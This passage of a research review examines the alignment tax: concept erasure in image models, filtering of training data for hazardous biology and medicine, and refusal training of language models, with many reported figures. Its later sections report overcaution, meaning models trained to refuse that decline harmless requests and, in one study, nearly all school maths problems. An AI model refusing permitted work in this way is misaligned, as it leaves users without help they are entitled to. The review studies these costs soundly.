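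The constant $L$ comes from a smoothness assumption, which is that shifting a representation by a distance $d$ changes the probability of drawing a concept by at most $L \times d$. If erasure cuts a prompt's probability of producing a horse from 1 to at most $\varepsilon$, the prompt's representation must have shifted by at least $(1 - \varepsilon)/L$. The other main assumption is that robust erasure shifts every point in the target's region by at least some minimum distance. Since other concepts occupy a share $\kappa$ of that region, their prompts shift too. Wang and colleagues estimate $L$ at 0.174 by comparing prompts in the original model. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the target must then shift by at least about 5.5, and other concepts by an average of at least 1.5 if $\kappa$ is 0.27, or 4.9 if it is 0.89.

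The proof also needs a third assumption, stated only in the appendix, that a random prompt for some other concept lands in the shared area with a probability of at least $\kappa$. This looks doubtful because $\kappa$ measures the share of the target's region that other concepts cover, not the share of their regions that the target covers. If a model can draw a thousand other things and only five overlap with dogs, at most 0.5% of prompts spread evenly over those thousand can land in the shared area, even if $\kappa$ is 0.89. The bound is therefore more believable for close neighbours than for everything else a model can draw.

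The bound also applies to shifts in a concept's representation, not to damage in the pictures. Smoothness limits how much a picture can change for a given shift but sets no minimum, so in principle a donkey's representation could move without making pictures of donkeys worse. A developer who only wants the word "horse" to stop working doesn't need robust erasure. If some other prompt still reliably produces horses, $\varepsilon$ is close to 1 and the bound is close to zero.

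### Thirteen methods on five concepts

Wang and colleagues used thirteen methods to erase dogs, bears, horses, cats and castles from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They then generated pictures from prompts that named the target, only hinted at it ("a jockey at the racetrack"), named a neighbour, or named something unrelated, such as a cactus. Neighbour preservation is how often neighbours were recognisable after erasure, as a percentage of how often they were before.

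The table shows averages over the five concepts, except for SAeUron, where they are over the four animals. "Target removed" is the share of pictures that don't show the target when the prompt names it.

| Method | What it changes | Target removed | Neighbours preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEREO | Weights | 99.8% | 18.0% |
| CPE | Weights | 99.6% | 71.9% |
| SLD | Drawing process | 99.6% | 58.8% |
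| RECE | Weights | 99.4% | 56.1% |
| AdvUnlearn | Weights | 98.5% | 71.5% |
| TRUST | Weights | 94.2% | 76.4% |
| SalUn | Weights | 93.7% | 58.4% |
| SAFREE | Drawing process | 91.4% | 64.7% |
| SEOT | Drawing process | 82.6% | 85.1% |
| ESD | Weights | 80.7% | 80.6% |
| UCE | Weights | 80.6% | 88.6% |
| EDiff | Weights | 79.4% | 73.4% |
| SAeUron | Drawing process | 78.4% | 59.0% |

No method removed more than 90% of the target while preserving more than 80% of the neighbours. STEREO, the strongest eraser, searches for alternative prompts that bring the target back and suppresses everything in the space they span. SEOT is much gentler and only adjusts the prompt's representation while the model generates the image. Prompts that referred to the target indirectly produced it 58.7% of the time in the original model, 24.5% after SEOT and 3.5% after STEREO. But some methods are better than others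 on both measures. CPE removed slightly more of the target than RECE and preserved far more of the neighbours.

The best way to see whether entanglement matters is to compare concepts under the same strong method. The next table does this for STEREO and AdvUnlearn, which both removed at least 93% of every target.

| Target | Estimated κ | Neighbours | Preserved by STEREO | Preserved by AdvUnlearn |
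|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castle | 0.27 | Fortress, palace, citadel, keep, manor, cathedral | 31.96% | 83.10% |
| Cat | 0.77 | Kitten, lynx, leopard, tiger, cheetah | 27.60% | 72.40% |
| Horse | 0.81 | Pony, mare, donkey, stallion, foal, zebra, mule | 14.71% | 71.42% |
| Bear | 0.82 | Grizzly, panda, polar bear, koala, cub | 13.75% | 67.37% |
| Dog | 0.89 | Puppy, labrador, husky, beagle, retriever | 1.81% | 63.05% |

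Under both methods, preservation falls with every increase in $\kappa$. Stronger forgetting doesn't explain the AdvUnlearn results, because AdvUnlearn damaged the neighbours of dogs most even though it removed a smaller share of dogs than of any other target. The choice of method matters more than the choice of concept, however. STEREO damaged the neighbours of castles, the concept with the lowest overlap, more than AdvUnlearn damaged the neighbours of dogs.

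The dog result of 1.81% is largely a sign of success, because all five neighbours are dogs. A developer who wants a model to stop drawing dogs presumably wants it to stop drawing labradors too. Wang and colleagues' definition of robust erasure requires this, since a picture of a labrador contains a dog. Amara and colleagues avoid counting this kind of success as damage by treating "kitten" as part of the target when they erase cats.

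The same problem inflates the estimates of $\kappa$. Mares alone cover 78% of the horse points, while donkeys cover 41%, zebras 30% and mules 22%. An estimate based only on the last three would be between 0.41 and 0.81, still above the 0.27 for castles. Cats are probably the fairest comparison with castles, since four of their five neighbours are other species. The neighbours of cats did only 4 points worse than those of castles under STEREO and 11 points worse under AdvUnlearn, although the estimated overlap is almost three times as high. Entanglement seems to matter, but much less than the contrast between castle and dog suggests.

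Wang and colleagues also tested four methods on snakes, fish, trees, butterflies and cars, whose estimated $\kappa$ rises in that order from 0.37 to 0.83. Nearly all the neighbours are kinds of the target, such as cobras for snakes, so the comparison between concepts is more even. STEREO removed at least 99% of every target and preserved 25%, 23%, 27%, 19% and 16% of the neighbours, respectively. The estimate can be low even when every neighbour belongs to the target's category, as it is for snakes.

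### How much depends on the layer

The bound concerns shifts in representations, so Wang and colleagues measured those too. After STEREO, the neighbours' representations had shifted by an average of 76 for castles and 233 to 257 for the four animals. If the bound held exactly, these shifts would imply almost the same $L$ for every concept, between 0.0032 and 0.0035. They take this as support for the theory.

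But they measured the shifts at a later layer than the one they used to estimate $\kappa$, and the theorem requires both to come from the same layer. At the later layer, the estimated $\kappa$ is 0.39 for castles, slightly above the 0.36 for cats. Repeating the calculation with that layer's estimates gives values of $L$ from about 0.0015 to 0.0050, a more than threefold spread. The close fit therefore seems to depend on combining two layers. Larger shifts still tend to go with larger $\kappa$, but the rank correlation falls from 0.9 to 0.6.

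The estimate for castles ranges from 0.00 to 0.39 across the six layers tested. At the usual layer, it is 0.77 early in the drawing process and 0.27 halfway through. The ranking of the five targets is more stable, with correlations of at least 0.8 between the usual layer and each of the others. Like the entanglement score, $\kappa$ is better for ranking concepts within one model than for predicting how much damage to expect.

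### Larger and newer models

Wang and colleagues used ESD to erase three concepts from SDXL, a later Stable Diffusion model. The estimated $\kappa$ was 0.65 for cats, 0.72 for castles and 0.92 for dogs, and ESD preserved 91%, 85% and 77% of their neighbours, respectively. Castles now ranked above cats in overlap, and erasing castles now damaged neighbours more than erasing cats did. ESD also removed dogs least thoroughly, so stronger erasure doesn't explain the order. Still, three concepts would fall into the predicted order by chance one time in six.

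FLUX, a newer model with a different architecture, has no equivalent of the layer used to measure $\kappa$. A substitute measure was close to 1 even for the overlap between aeroplanes and teapots, so it couldn't be used to test whether damage rises with $\kappa$. When ESD removed dogs, cats or castles, it preserved only 36% to 41% of neighbouring concepts, compared with at least 95% of unrelated ones. The damage was again concentrated near the target, but it was almost as bad when removing castles as when removing dogs.

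ESD removed 75% to 78% of dogs from each of the three models, but preserved 94% of the neighbours in Stable Diffusion 1.4, 77% in SDXL and 36% in FLUX. Young's theory of the alignment tax allows for overlap to shrink as models grow, but these results show no sign of that. However, the models differ in much more than size, and the ESD settings also differed between them.

All of these targets are everyday objects and animals. Wang and colleagues did not test artistic styles, real people or harmful content, which are what developers usually want to remove.

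### Nude images and human bodies in Stable Diffusion

The best-known claim about entanglement in image generators is that Stability AI made versions 2 and 3 of Stable Diffusion bad at drawing people by removing nude images from the training data. This claim is about filtering training data, not erasing a concept from a trained model. The company has confirmed part of the claim for version 2 but not for version 3.

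Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0 in November 2022. According to Fortune (2022), the company's founder, Emad Mostaque, told users that it had to block either images of children or pornographic images, presumably because a model that can draw both can combine them. The version history on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, shows that the developers filtered the training images with a classifier for explicit content, at a strict threshold of 0.1.

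Stability AI described the result two weeks later in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022). The model's pictures of buildings, interiors, wildlife and landscapes had greatly improved with the new dataset, but the filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset". Users therefore had to work harder to get good pictures of people. For version 2.1, the company loosened the filter's threshold to 0.98, trained the model further, and reported better anatomy and hands.

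The company said that its filter made the model worse at drawing people, a subject close to the restricted one. But it blamed the loss of pictures of people in general, many of which the filter had removed by mistake, and did not say that a model needs nudes to learn anatomy. A more accurate filter might have done much less damage. But the looser threshold may also have let some nudity back in, so the improvement doesn't prove that nudes were irrelevant.

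Neither comparison isolates the effect of the filter, because version 2.0 also had a new text encoder, the part of the model that processes the prompt, and version 2.1 had at least 210,000 extra training steps. Gandikota and colleagues point out that training such models takes so much compute, 150,000 GPU-hours for version 2.0, that it is hard to establish what caused any change in quality.

They also found that version 2.0 still drew exposed body parts despite the filter. On 4,703 prompts likely to produce inappropriate images, it did so in 417 pictures, compared with 796 for version 1.4. People nevertheless almost stopped using version 2 for pornography. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) counted 128 search results for explicit content from version 2 models, compared with more than 179,000 for version 1 and 300,000 for SDXL. According to the paper, changes in architecture and users' preferences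 may have contributed to the difference. Version 2's poor drawings of people in general could also have put these users off.

The evidence for version 3 is weaker. After Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 3 Medium in June 2024, users posted many pictures of mangled hands and women with upside-down bodies on a Reddit forum, 404 Media reported. Many blamed the removal of adult images. The model's technical paper, *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), confirms that the developers filtered out sexual content. But they also removed near-duplicates and images with low aesthetic ratings, and either step could have made some poses rarer in the training data.

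Stability AI acknowledged in its *License Update* that the model had problems with body poses and with words that appeared too rarely in the training data. That would fit a shortage caused by the filter, but the company did not name the filter as the cause. It released version 3.5 in October 2024 with a picture of a woman lying on grass, a pose the earlier model was notorious for getting wrong. The statement quoted in PetaPixel's *Stable Diffusion 3.5 Can Generate Pictures of Women Lying Down on Grass* (2024) says only that the earlier model had not fully met the company's standards. To test the users' explanation properly, researchers would need to train the same model on two datasets that differ only in whether they include nudes, then compare how well each version draws clothed people.

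## Is it cheaper never to teach the topic?

Filtering a topic out of the training data leaves nothing to unlearn, so it avoids the main cause of damage in the unlearning experiments, which was changing weights that neighbouring knowledge also uses. When Jeung and colleagues retrained a model without one of their five documents, it lost almost no knowledge of the professors who also appeared in the other four.

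But a filter also removes harmless material, as Stability AI's filter did with ordinary pictures of people. Even a filter that made no mistakes could make the model somewhat less capable if the missing text would have helped it learn something else.

### Precision and recall

A filter's recall is the share of the topic's text that it removes. Its precision is the share of the removed text that really is about the topic. If a share $b$ of the training text is on the topic, a filter with recall $r$ and precision $p$ also removes harmless text amounting to

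$$b\,r\,\frac{1-p}{p}$$

of the whole. Suppose that 1% of the text is on the topic and the filter catches 98% of it. At 90% precision, the model loses about 0.1% of its training text unnecessarily. At 44% precision it loses 1.2%, and at 11% it loses 7.9%.

Entanglement makes a filter less precise, so the model loses more capability. A filter that looked for the name Carmen Montenegro would catch nearly everything about her and almost nothing else. Papers on enhancing viruses share their vocabulary with papers on vaccines, so a filter has to either miss some of the virus-enhancement papers or remove some of the vaccine papers. The harmless text it removes will come mostly from related subjects, so the loss will be concentrated there.

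Shilov and colleagues say that the hazardous-biology classifier of O'Brien and colleagues had 44% precision at 98% recall, and that this led to the removal of over 8% of the training data. But the original paper gives those figures for the keyword list, which flags documents for the classifier to check. Some of the list's 6,178 terms are as specialised as "subgenus sarbecovirus", but others, such as "bioinformatics" and "immunosuppressive therapies", are common in ordinary science and medicine.

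The list's precision on real web pages was probably much lower than 44%, because that figure comes from a test set in which over a third of the documents were on the topic, a far higher share than on the web. To train their classifier, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model judge about 75,000 web pages that the list had flagged, and it classed only 11% of them as on the topic. A version of the classifier with a high threshold removed 0.94% of the web documents, about 11% as many as the list alone, which removed 8.42%. The two estimates aren't independent, because the classifier learned partly from the language model's judgments. But if they are about right, some 30 million of the 35 million documents that the list removed were harmless.

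### Test scores after filtering hazardous biology

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, first on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens with more science and more worked questions. They left the data for one model unfiltered. For another, they filtered the data with the keyword list in both stages. For a third, they used the keyword list in the first stage, and the list followed by the classifier in the second. The two filtered models trained on some of the remaining text more than once, so that all three models trained on the same amount.

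The researchers measured hazardous knowledge with two harder versions of the WMDP biology questions, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original. One version leaves out 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. The other hides the options and checks which answer the model gives the highest probability.

| Test | No filter | List in both stages | List, then list and classifier |
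|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, options shown | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Hazardous biology, options hidden | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU, 57 subjects | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| PIQA, everyday physical reasoning | 76.4% | 75.7% | 76.9% |
| HellaSwag, plausible continuations | 55.8% | 55.9% | 55.8% |
| LAMBADA, last word of a passage | 47.1% | 47.3% | 54.1% |

Both filters cut accuracy on hazardous-knowledge questions to near the 25% expected from guessing when the model couldn't see the answer options, and they barely changed general scores. The exceptions may be noise, because the same model's score can apparently vary by several points between evaluations. Elsewhere in the paper, the unfiltered model gets different scores, 45.7% on MMLU and 51.9% on LAMBADA.

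As in the unlearning experiments, a small drop in the MMLU average could include a large loss in subjects close to the target. If all subjects count equally, a 1.7-point drop in the average could mean a drop of about 24 points in the four closest subjects, which are virology, medical genetics, and high-school and college biology. O'Brien and colleagues tested high-school and college biology separately but published the results only in a bar chart. They left virology and medical genetics out of that test because these subjects overlap too much with the hazardous questions. That is reasonable for subjects they meant to restrict, but it also excludes the related subjects most likely to be harmed. Their conclusion that filtering caused no apparent degradation covers only capabilities outside biology.

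The third model's filtering partly protected adjacent knowledge. In the second stage, the researchers replaced the documents they removed with ones that the list had flagged but the classifier had approved, which kept the amount of science about the same. This may be why the model's MMLU score held up better than the score of the model filtered with the list alone, although the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

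They also compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method related to RMU that scrambles a trained model's representations of hazardous text. Both had similarly small effects on the general tests. But further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles soon undid the circuit breaking, while the filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of training on hazardous-biology papers. Even the most compute-intensive version of the filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

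### Narrow filters, broad filters and gradient masking

Shilov and colleagues measured adjacent knowledge in their Wikipedia experiment. They trained models with 254 million weights and tried to remove biology in three ways. A narrow filter removed the articles labelled as biology. A broad filter also removed those on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. The third method was gradient masking, which gathers biology into a small set of weights that the developer deletes after training. They trained all the models for the same number of steps.

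To make the losses easier to interpret, the researchers trained unfiltered models of four sizes and fitted a curve relating prediction loss to training compute. They used the curve to estimate how much compute an unfiltered model would need to do as badly on a subject as the filtered model. The table shows how far this estimate falls below the full training compute, so a higher figure means more lost knowledge and a negative figure means an improvement.

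| Method | Biology | Adjacent subjects | General subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Broad filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The narrow filter is the best test of whether leaving a topic out of training, without unlearning anything, harms adjacent subjects. It kept every article labelled as medicine or chemistry, yet the model got worse at those subjects and better at general ones. General knowledge improved because the model trained on other articles in place of the biology ones. Those included more medicine and chemistry, so the 7% loss probably understates the harm from removing biology. If the extra training helped adjacent subjects as much as general ones, the underlying loss was about 15%.

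These conversions are rough. The narrow filter gave the model only about 4% more general text, so a 10% improvement seems too large to come from the extra text alone. But the difference between adjacent and general subjects is in the expected direction. This matters for the theory because leaving out a whole subject can evidently affect neighbouring subjects, even though retraining without one example hardly affects its neighbours in the linear model of *Forgetting Has Neighbors*.

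This has two plausible explanations. Each article had only one label, so some articles removed as biology must also have contained medicine or chemistry. Or knowing biology may help a model learn medicine, in which case even a perfect filter would do some damage. The experiment can't distinguish between the two. Shilov and colleagues favour the second, and expect the loss in related subjects to be larger with a perfect filter, because it would also remove the biology inside medical articles.

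The broad filter reduced knowledge of adjacent subjects far more than the narrower filter did, but reduced biology knowledge only slightly more. Most of the loss in adjacent subjects came from removing articles about them, not from spillover. A developer's choice of what to filter can therefore matter more than how far the damage spreads beyond it. But entanglement is also the reason to consider a broad filter, since a developer removing an isolated topic, such as an invented novelist, would have no reason to remove chemistry too.

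Gradient masking removed the most biology, and it harmed adjacent subjects more than the narrow filter did but less than the other filter. It also made the model slightly worse at general subjects, by 5% in the detailed results and 6% in the paper's summary. Shilov and colleagues argue that masking has the best retain–forget trade-off, because at any given loss on the other subjects it had the highest loss on biology. That is true of the curves they recorded during training, but a developer chooses between finished models. Compared with the narrow filter, masking reduced capability in adjacent subjects by another 31 percentage points, and left biology capability equivalent to about 1% of the original compute instead of 5%. Removing that extra biology may justify the greater harm to adjacent subjects if the restricted topic is a pathogen, but not if it is a copyrighted novel.

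Masking has a clearer advantage when the labels are unreliable. In the experiment with English and Spanish stories, the filtered model's Spanish improved quickly when the filter missed even a few Spanish stories, while masking was much less sensitive to missed stories. A developer using masking may therefore have less need to label borderline text as restricted. However, the masked model's English was slightly worse at most of the error rates tested.

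Shilov and colleagues repeated the Wikipedia experiment with military topics as the target, and history, biography and transport as the neighbours. The three methods compared much as they had for biology, so the pattern isn't peculiar to that topic. The researchers didn't convert the military results into compute, so we can't rank the two topics by how much capability the model lost when each was removed.

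### Removing words instead of documents

A more precise filter should do less harm to a model's knowledge of adjacent subjects. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested this by filtering individual tokens. They tried to remove medicine while keeping biology, in models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. A small classifier marked the medical tokens in a collection of educational web pages. In one version, called loss masking, the model still read these tokens but did not learn to predict them. The other version, called removal, also replaced them with a placeholder.

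Medical text was spread very widely, and only about 23% of the documents contained no medical tokens. A document-level classifier flagged 18% of the documents, but only half of the tokens in those were medical. Filtering whole documents therefore leaves many scattered medical passages in place and removes a lot of non-medical text. Much of that non-medical text is presumably ordinary wording, so less useful biology would be lost than the figure of one half suggests.

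Rathi and Radford compared the two kinds of filter at equal strength by training models with 521 million weights and removing between 3% and 50% of the tokens. At the same loss on medical text, the models with token filtering consistently had a lower loss on biology papers. At least part of the damage to adjacent knowledge therefore comes from using a coarse filter and is avoidable.

Both kinds of filtering also became steadily more effective at removing medical knowledge as models grew. At 1.8 billion weights, a model trained on unfiltered data could match the token-removal model's loss on medical text with about one seven-thousandth of the compute, and the document-filtered model's loss with about one thirtieth.

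On multiple-choice tests, the largest models scored close to guessing on two sets of medical exam questions after either kind of filtering. Token filtering slightly lowered their biology scores and had no effect on other sciences or on subjects outside science. Document filtering led to about the same scores on the retained subjects but higher scores on two of the three medical tests, showing that it left more medical knowledge intact. So even token filtering, the most precise method in these studies, harmed adjacent knowledge slightly more than distant knowledge.

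That small loss depends on what counts as medicine. Rathi and Radford classed virology, immunology, human physiology and medical genetics as medicine, so the biology they kept did not include the fields closest to it. Models of this size also have fairly little biology knowledge to lose, and a more capable model might lose more.

The balance between precision and recall also matters when filtering tokens. When Rathi and Radford lowered the classifier's threshold so that it marked more tokens, the models got worse at everything, but proportionally less so at the retained subjects than at medicine. Larger models could recover some of the loss by learning from the remaining text. A developer with a poor classifier can therefore still restrict a topic by filtering very aggressively, if they can afford the compute for a larger model to offset part of the loss from entanglement.

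Filtering also requires enough other text to replace what is removed. In the hazardous-biology and Wikipedia experiments, the filtered models trained for as long as the unfiltered ones, with other text replacing what the filter had removed. A developer who has already used nearly all the good text on a subject can only repeat what remains after filtering.

### Filtering by AI companies

Several large AI companies filter their training data for safety. Shilov and colleagues cite documents from OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Google. In August 2025, however, O'Brien and colleagues wrote that the companies that had recently mentioned filtering harmful content had not given precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked the result. Without those details, outsiders can't tell how much the filters reduce the models' capabilities.

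Chen and colleagues published a filtering experiment on Anthropic's website that year. Rathi and Radford cite it and the work of O'Brien and colleagues as showing that good document filters can suppress knowledge related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Text about weapons is probably a much smaller share of a company's training data than medical text was in Rathi and Radford's experiment, so the loss should be smaller.

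But larger models might need stricter filters. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew to 1.8 billion weights, but they warn that the trend could reverse if very capable models can learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses. A company worried about this would aim for higher recall and so lose more harmless text.

### Restoring the knowledge for approved users

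A developer can switch off a safeguard classifier for an approved vaccine researcher, but can't restore knowledge filtered out of the training data in the same way. One solution is to supply the missing text with the question. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of hazardous-biology papers. When given the relevant abstract with each question, the filtered and unfiltered models both did well. The filtered models had apparently lost facts about the topic but could still read about it.

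The researchers suggest that a company could therefore give trusted users access to a database of restricted papers and withhold it from everyone else. This option seems to be an advantage of filtering, since models with circuit breaking could not use the abstracts properly. But an attacker who finds the papers can also supply them to the model.

With gradient masking, one training run can produce both a knowledgeable model and a restricted one, because the developer can keep a copy of the model from before the deletion. In the standard version, this copy was only as good at biology as a normal model trained with 85% less compute. Shilov and colleagues reduced this penalty to 30% by letting biology articles change more of the shared weights. After deletion, the looser version still had a biology penalty of 88%, compared with about 95% for filtering. A developer who wants both models from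 one run therefore has to accept a somewhat weaker restriction.

A third option is to teach the filtered model the topic later. Rathi and Radford found that leaving the first 40% of training unfiltered made filtering about ten times less effective, so most of filtering's effect comes early in training. They infer that a developer could add the missing material near the end of training fairly efficiently, without starting over.

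### Refusals after filtering

Filtering alone doesn't teach a model to decline questions about the missing topic. Rathi and Radford's filtered models often gave fluent but wrong answers to medical questions. When asked how adults get botulism, a form of food poisoning, one model's answer listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. A developer would probably want such a model to refuse, and the kind of filter affects how well it learns to refuse.

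Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to refuse health questions while still following ordinary instructions. The model trained with token removal refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, and refused ordinary requests no more often. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions, so filtering had led to unwanted refusals as well as lost knowledge. This problem mostly disappeared when the researchers trained the models to produce a single refusal marker instead of a sentence, so it may depend on how the models are trained to refuse.

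One proposed explanation for why token filtering helps is that the model only has to distinguish the kinds of text it learned to predict from the kinds it did not. If so, the model should be bad at telling different parts of the missing topic apart. In a test on the smallest models, token filtering made it substantially harder to distinguish neurology from infectious disease using the models' representations. If a developer filtered out all of virology and later wanted the model to refuse only questions about making viruses more dangerous, the model would probably refuse many harmless virology questions too.

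## Does refusal training lower test scores and spread to harmless questions?

Refusal training often lowers a model's scores on tests with no dangerous questions, even though it is meant to change the model's behavior rather than its knowledge. Models also start refusing harmless requests. Entanglement with the refused topic seems to explain a good deal of these unnecessary refusals but little of the drop in scores.

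### Test scores after refusal training

Early evidence of an alignment tax comes from training that covered much more than refusals. Ouyang and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI's InstructGPT to give answers that people preferred. They mixed ordinary text back into the training to limit the damage to other abilities, according to *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Lin and colleagues (2024) found similar training made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and general question answering. These tasks have little to do with any topic a model would refuse. But the training also changed how the models answered ordinary requests, so the losses are weak evidence of what refusal training does.

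Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, tested refusals alone. They trained s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-weight model that reasons at length before answering, on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. One dataset, DirectRefusal, had the same kind of short, fixed reasoning before every refusal. The other, a sample from the earlier SafeChain dataset, had long reasoning.

| Test | Before | After short refusals | After long refusals |
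|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition maths | 40.0% | 13.3% | 30.0% |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 58.6% | 35.4% | 51.5% |
| MATH-500, advanced maths | 91.6% | 48.8% | 87.4% |
| Harmful answers to harmful questions | 60.4% | 0.8% | 30.8% |

After training on a thousand short refusals, the model did worse on all three capability tests than the language model it was built from, which had scored 16.7%, 40.4% and 65.2% before being trained to reason. The refusal training more than erased the gains from the reasoning training.

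The long refusals did less damage, but they also stopped far fewer harmful answers, so the two columns show restrictions of different strengths. A model can also lose capability without becoming more restricted. When Huang and colleagues trained another reasoning model, LIMO, on the long refusals, its GPQA score fell from 49.5% to 41.4%, while its share of harmful answers rose from 29.5% to 30.5%.

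More recent measurements mostly show smaller losses. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of safety training on a DeepSeek reasoning model with 7 billion weights. The model averaged 65.5% on five tests of maths, coding and knowledge before this training, and between 60.0% and 63.5% after each of the five existing methods in the main comparison. Coding scores fell most, from 39.8% to between 29.5% and 36.1% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. MATH-500 scores fell by at most 4 points. The one large loss of knowledge was in a model with 14 billion weights, where a method called Alpha-Align cut the MMLU score from 67.7% to 51.1%.

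*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* trained two ordinary chat models, which don't reason at length, on 10,000 safety examples. The training used either good answers to imitate or pairs of better and worse answers. The table gives scores in per cent before and after training.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B, imitation | Llama 3.1 8B, pairs | Qwen 2.5 7B, imitation | Qwen 2.5 7B, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
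| MMLU, 57 subjects | 71.1 → 70.0 | 71.1 → 66.2 | 73.5 → 72.0 | 73.5 → 73.4 |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 22.9 → 24.6 | 22.9 → 23.6 | 34.2 → 34.2 | 34.2 → 31.3 |
| IFEval, following exact instructions | 67.3 → 57.1 | 67.3 → 41.2 | 64.3 → 57.3 | 64.3 → 63.2 |
| AdvGLUE, understanding altered text | 46.3 → 41.9 | 46.3 → 33.2 | 77.6 → 69.5 | 77.6 → 74.6 |

The models retained their knowledge fairly well but mainly got worse at following instructions exactly and at handling text altered to confuse them.

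### Closeness to the topic, or ordinary forgetting?

If entanglement with the refused topics caused these losses, scores should fall most on the subjects closest to those topics. Of the tests above, GPQA is probably the closest to dangerous topics, because it includes chemistry and biology. But GPQA scores hardly changed in the two chat models, while scores for instruction following, which isn't tied to any topic, fell by up to 26 points.

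The results for reasoning models are harder to interpret. In the experiment with short refusals, s1.1-32B lost 69% of its GPQA points above the 25% expected from guessing, 67% of its AIME points and 47% of its MATH-500 points. The loss on AIME was nearly as large as the loss on GPQA, even though competition maths has nothing to do with weapons or hate speech. Both tests are hard, so the differences in losses may reflect how much each test depends on long reasoning. A model trained on a thousand refusals with hardly any reasoning before them might well reason less on everything.

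Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran the most useful test of this in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. They suspected that training on refusals written by a person or another model damages reasoning because it pulls a model away from its own way of writing. So they had s1.1-7B, a smaller model in the same family, rewrite the reasoning and refusals in its own words, then trained it on the result. The refused questions stayed the same, so the topic can't explain any difference in damage.

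| Refusal dataset | Average reasoning score, original wording | Average reasoning score, reworded | Safe responses, original → reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% → 96.3% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% → 98.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% → 98.4% |

Before safety training, the model averaged 57.8% on the reasoning tests and gave safe responses 38.3% of the time. R1-ACT allows the cleanest comparison, because its two versions gave identical safety scores. Rewording it recovered more than half of the lost reasoning score. Rewording DirectRefusal recovered about three quarters, though the restriction also became slightly weaker. Rewording STAR-1 recovered only a fifth, so wording doesn't explain the whole loss. But when Xie and colleagues trained only a small addition to the weights on the reworded DirectRefusal data, the model averaged 59.2% on reasoning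 and 98.7% on safety. It could apparently learn to refuse all these topics without getting worse at maths or science.

Individual scores in this study are noisy. Two experiments with 600 examples in the original wording seem to have produced maths scores of 16.4% and 29.0%. The differences for DirectRefusal and R1-ACT are too large for this noise to matter much, but the difference for STAR-1 may not be.

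Other forms of further training also cause this kind of forgetting. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* treats it as one important source of the alignment tax, though poor data or badly calibrated refusals can also contribute. One traditional remedy is to mix ordinary examples into the training, as Ouyang and colleagues did. When the study's Llama model was trained on pairs, this remedy helped instruction following recover from 41.2% to 64.5%. But the model's score on StrongREJECT, a test of resistance to harmful requests, fell from 97.7% to 57.3%, about where it had been before any safety training. Much of the apparent recovery therefore came from weakening the restriction.

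Some of the drop in test scores may come from refusals rather than lost ability. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, took a version of Llama 3 that rarely refused anything and trained it on harmful questions paired with refusals, mixed with about 22,000 ordinary instructions. It then refused 96% of the problems in GSM8K, a test of school maths, and 99% of a set of database questions. A Qwen model trained the same way refused 30% and 74%. Marking refusals as wrong would lower both models' maths scores even if they could still solve the problems. Xie and colleagues found that their models' GSM8K score fell from 81.0% to 26.6% with DirectRefusal. They report that the models kept repeating stock phrases such as "I should not answer this question", which they say is why the models' maths answers shared so few words with the original answers. Some of the maths failures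 were therefore probably refusals.

The evidence favours forgetting and stray refusals over closeness to the refused topic as explanations for the lower scores, but none of these studies tested this directly. A direct test would train the same model to refuse an isolated topic and an entangled one, with the same number and style of refusals, and compare the losses. The studies also don't report scores for subjects such as virology separately, so the averages could hide a narrow loss near a refused topic, as they did after unlearning. Maths might even be entangled with refusal inside the model, as Young's theory allows, but none of the studies measured that.

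### Benchmarks of harmless requests

XSTest (Röttger and colleagues, 2024) was the first benchmark devoted to collateral refusals. It has 250 safe requests that resemble dangerous ones, such as requests about "killing" a computer program. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) notes that it also has 200 unsafe requests, which don't count towards the score for collateral refusals. OR-Bench, by Cui and colleagues, extended the idea to 80,000 requests in ten categories. Its first results covered 32 models, and the safer ones tended to refuse more harmless requests, according to *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026).

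Newer results on that link are mixed. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 models with public weights. On OR-Bench, the share of harmless requests refused ranged from 0.26% to 40.7% and had almost no correlation (−0.03) with the share of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer. Qwen 2.5 7B refused 0.8% of harmless requests and gave unsafe answers to 0.16% of harmful ones, while Airavata, an Indian model, did much worse on both, at 40.7% and 11.7%.

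In *SSP-Bench*, Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) generated new requests, tested 24 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude 4.5, and found a strong link between safety and collateral refusals. The choice of requests may explain part of the disagreement, because they deliberately favoured requests on which models differ.

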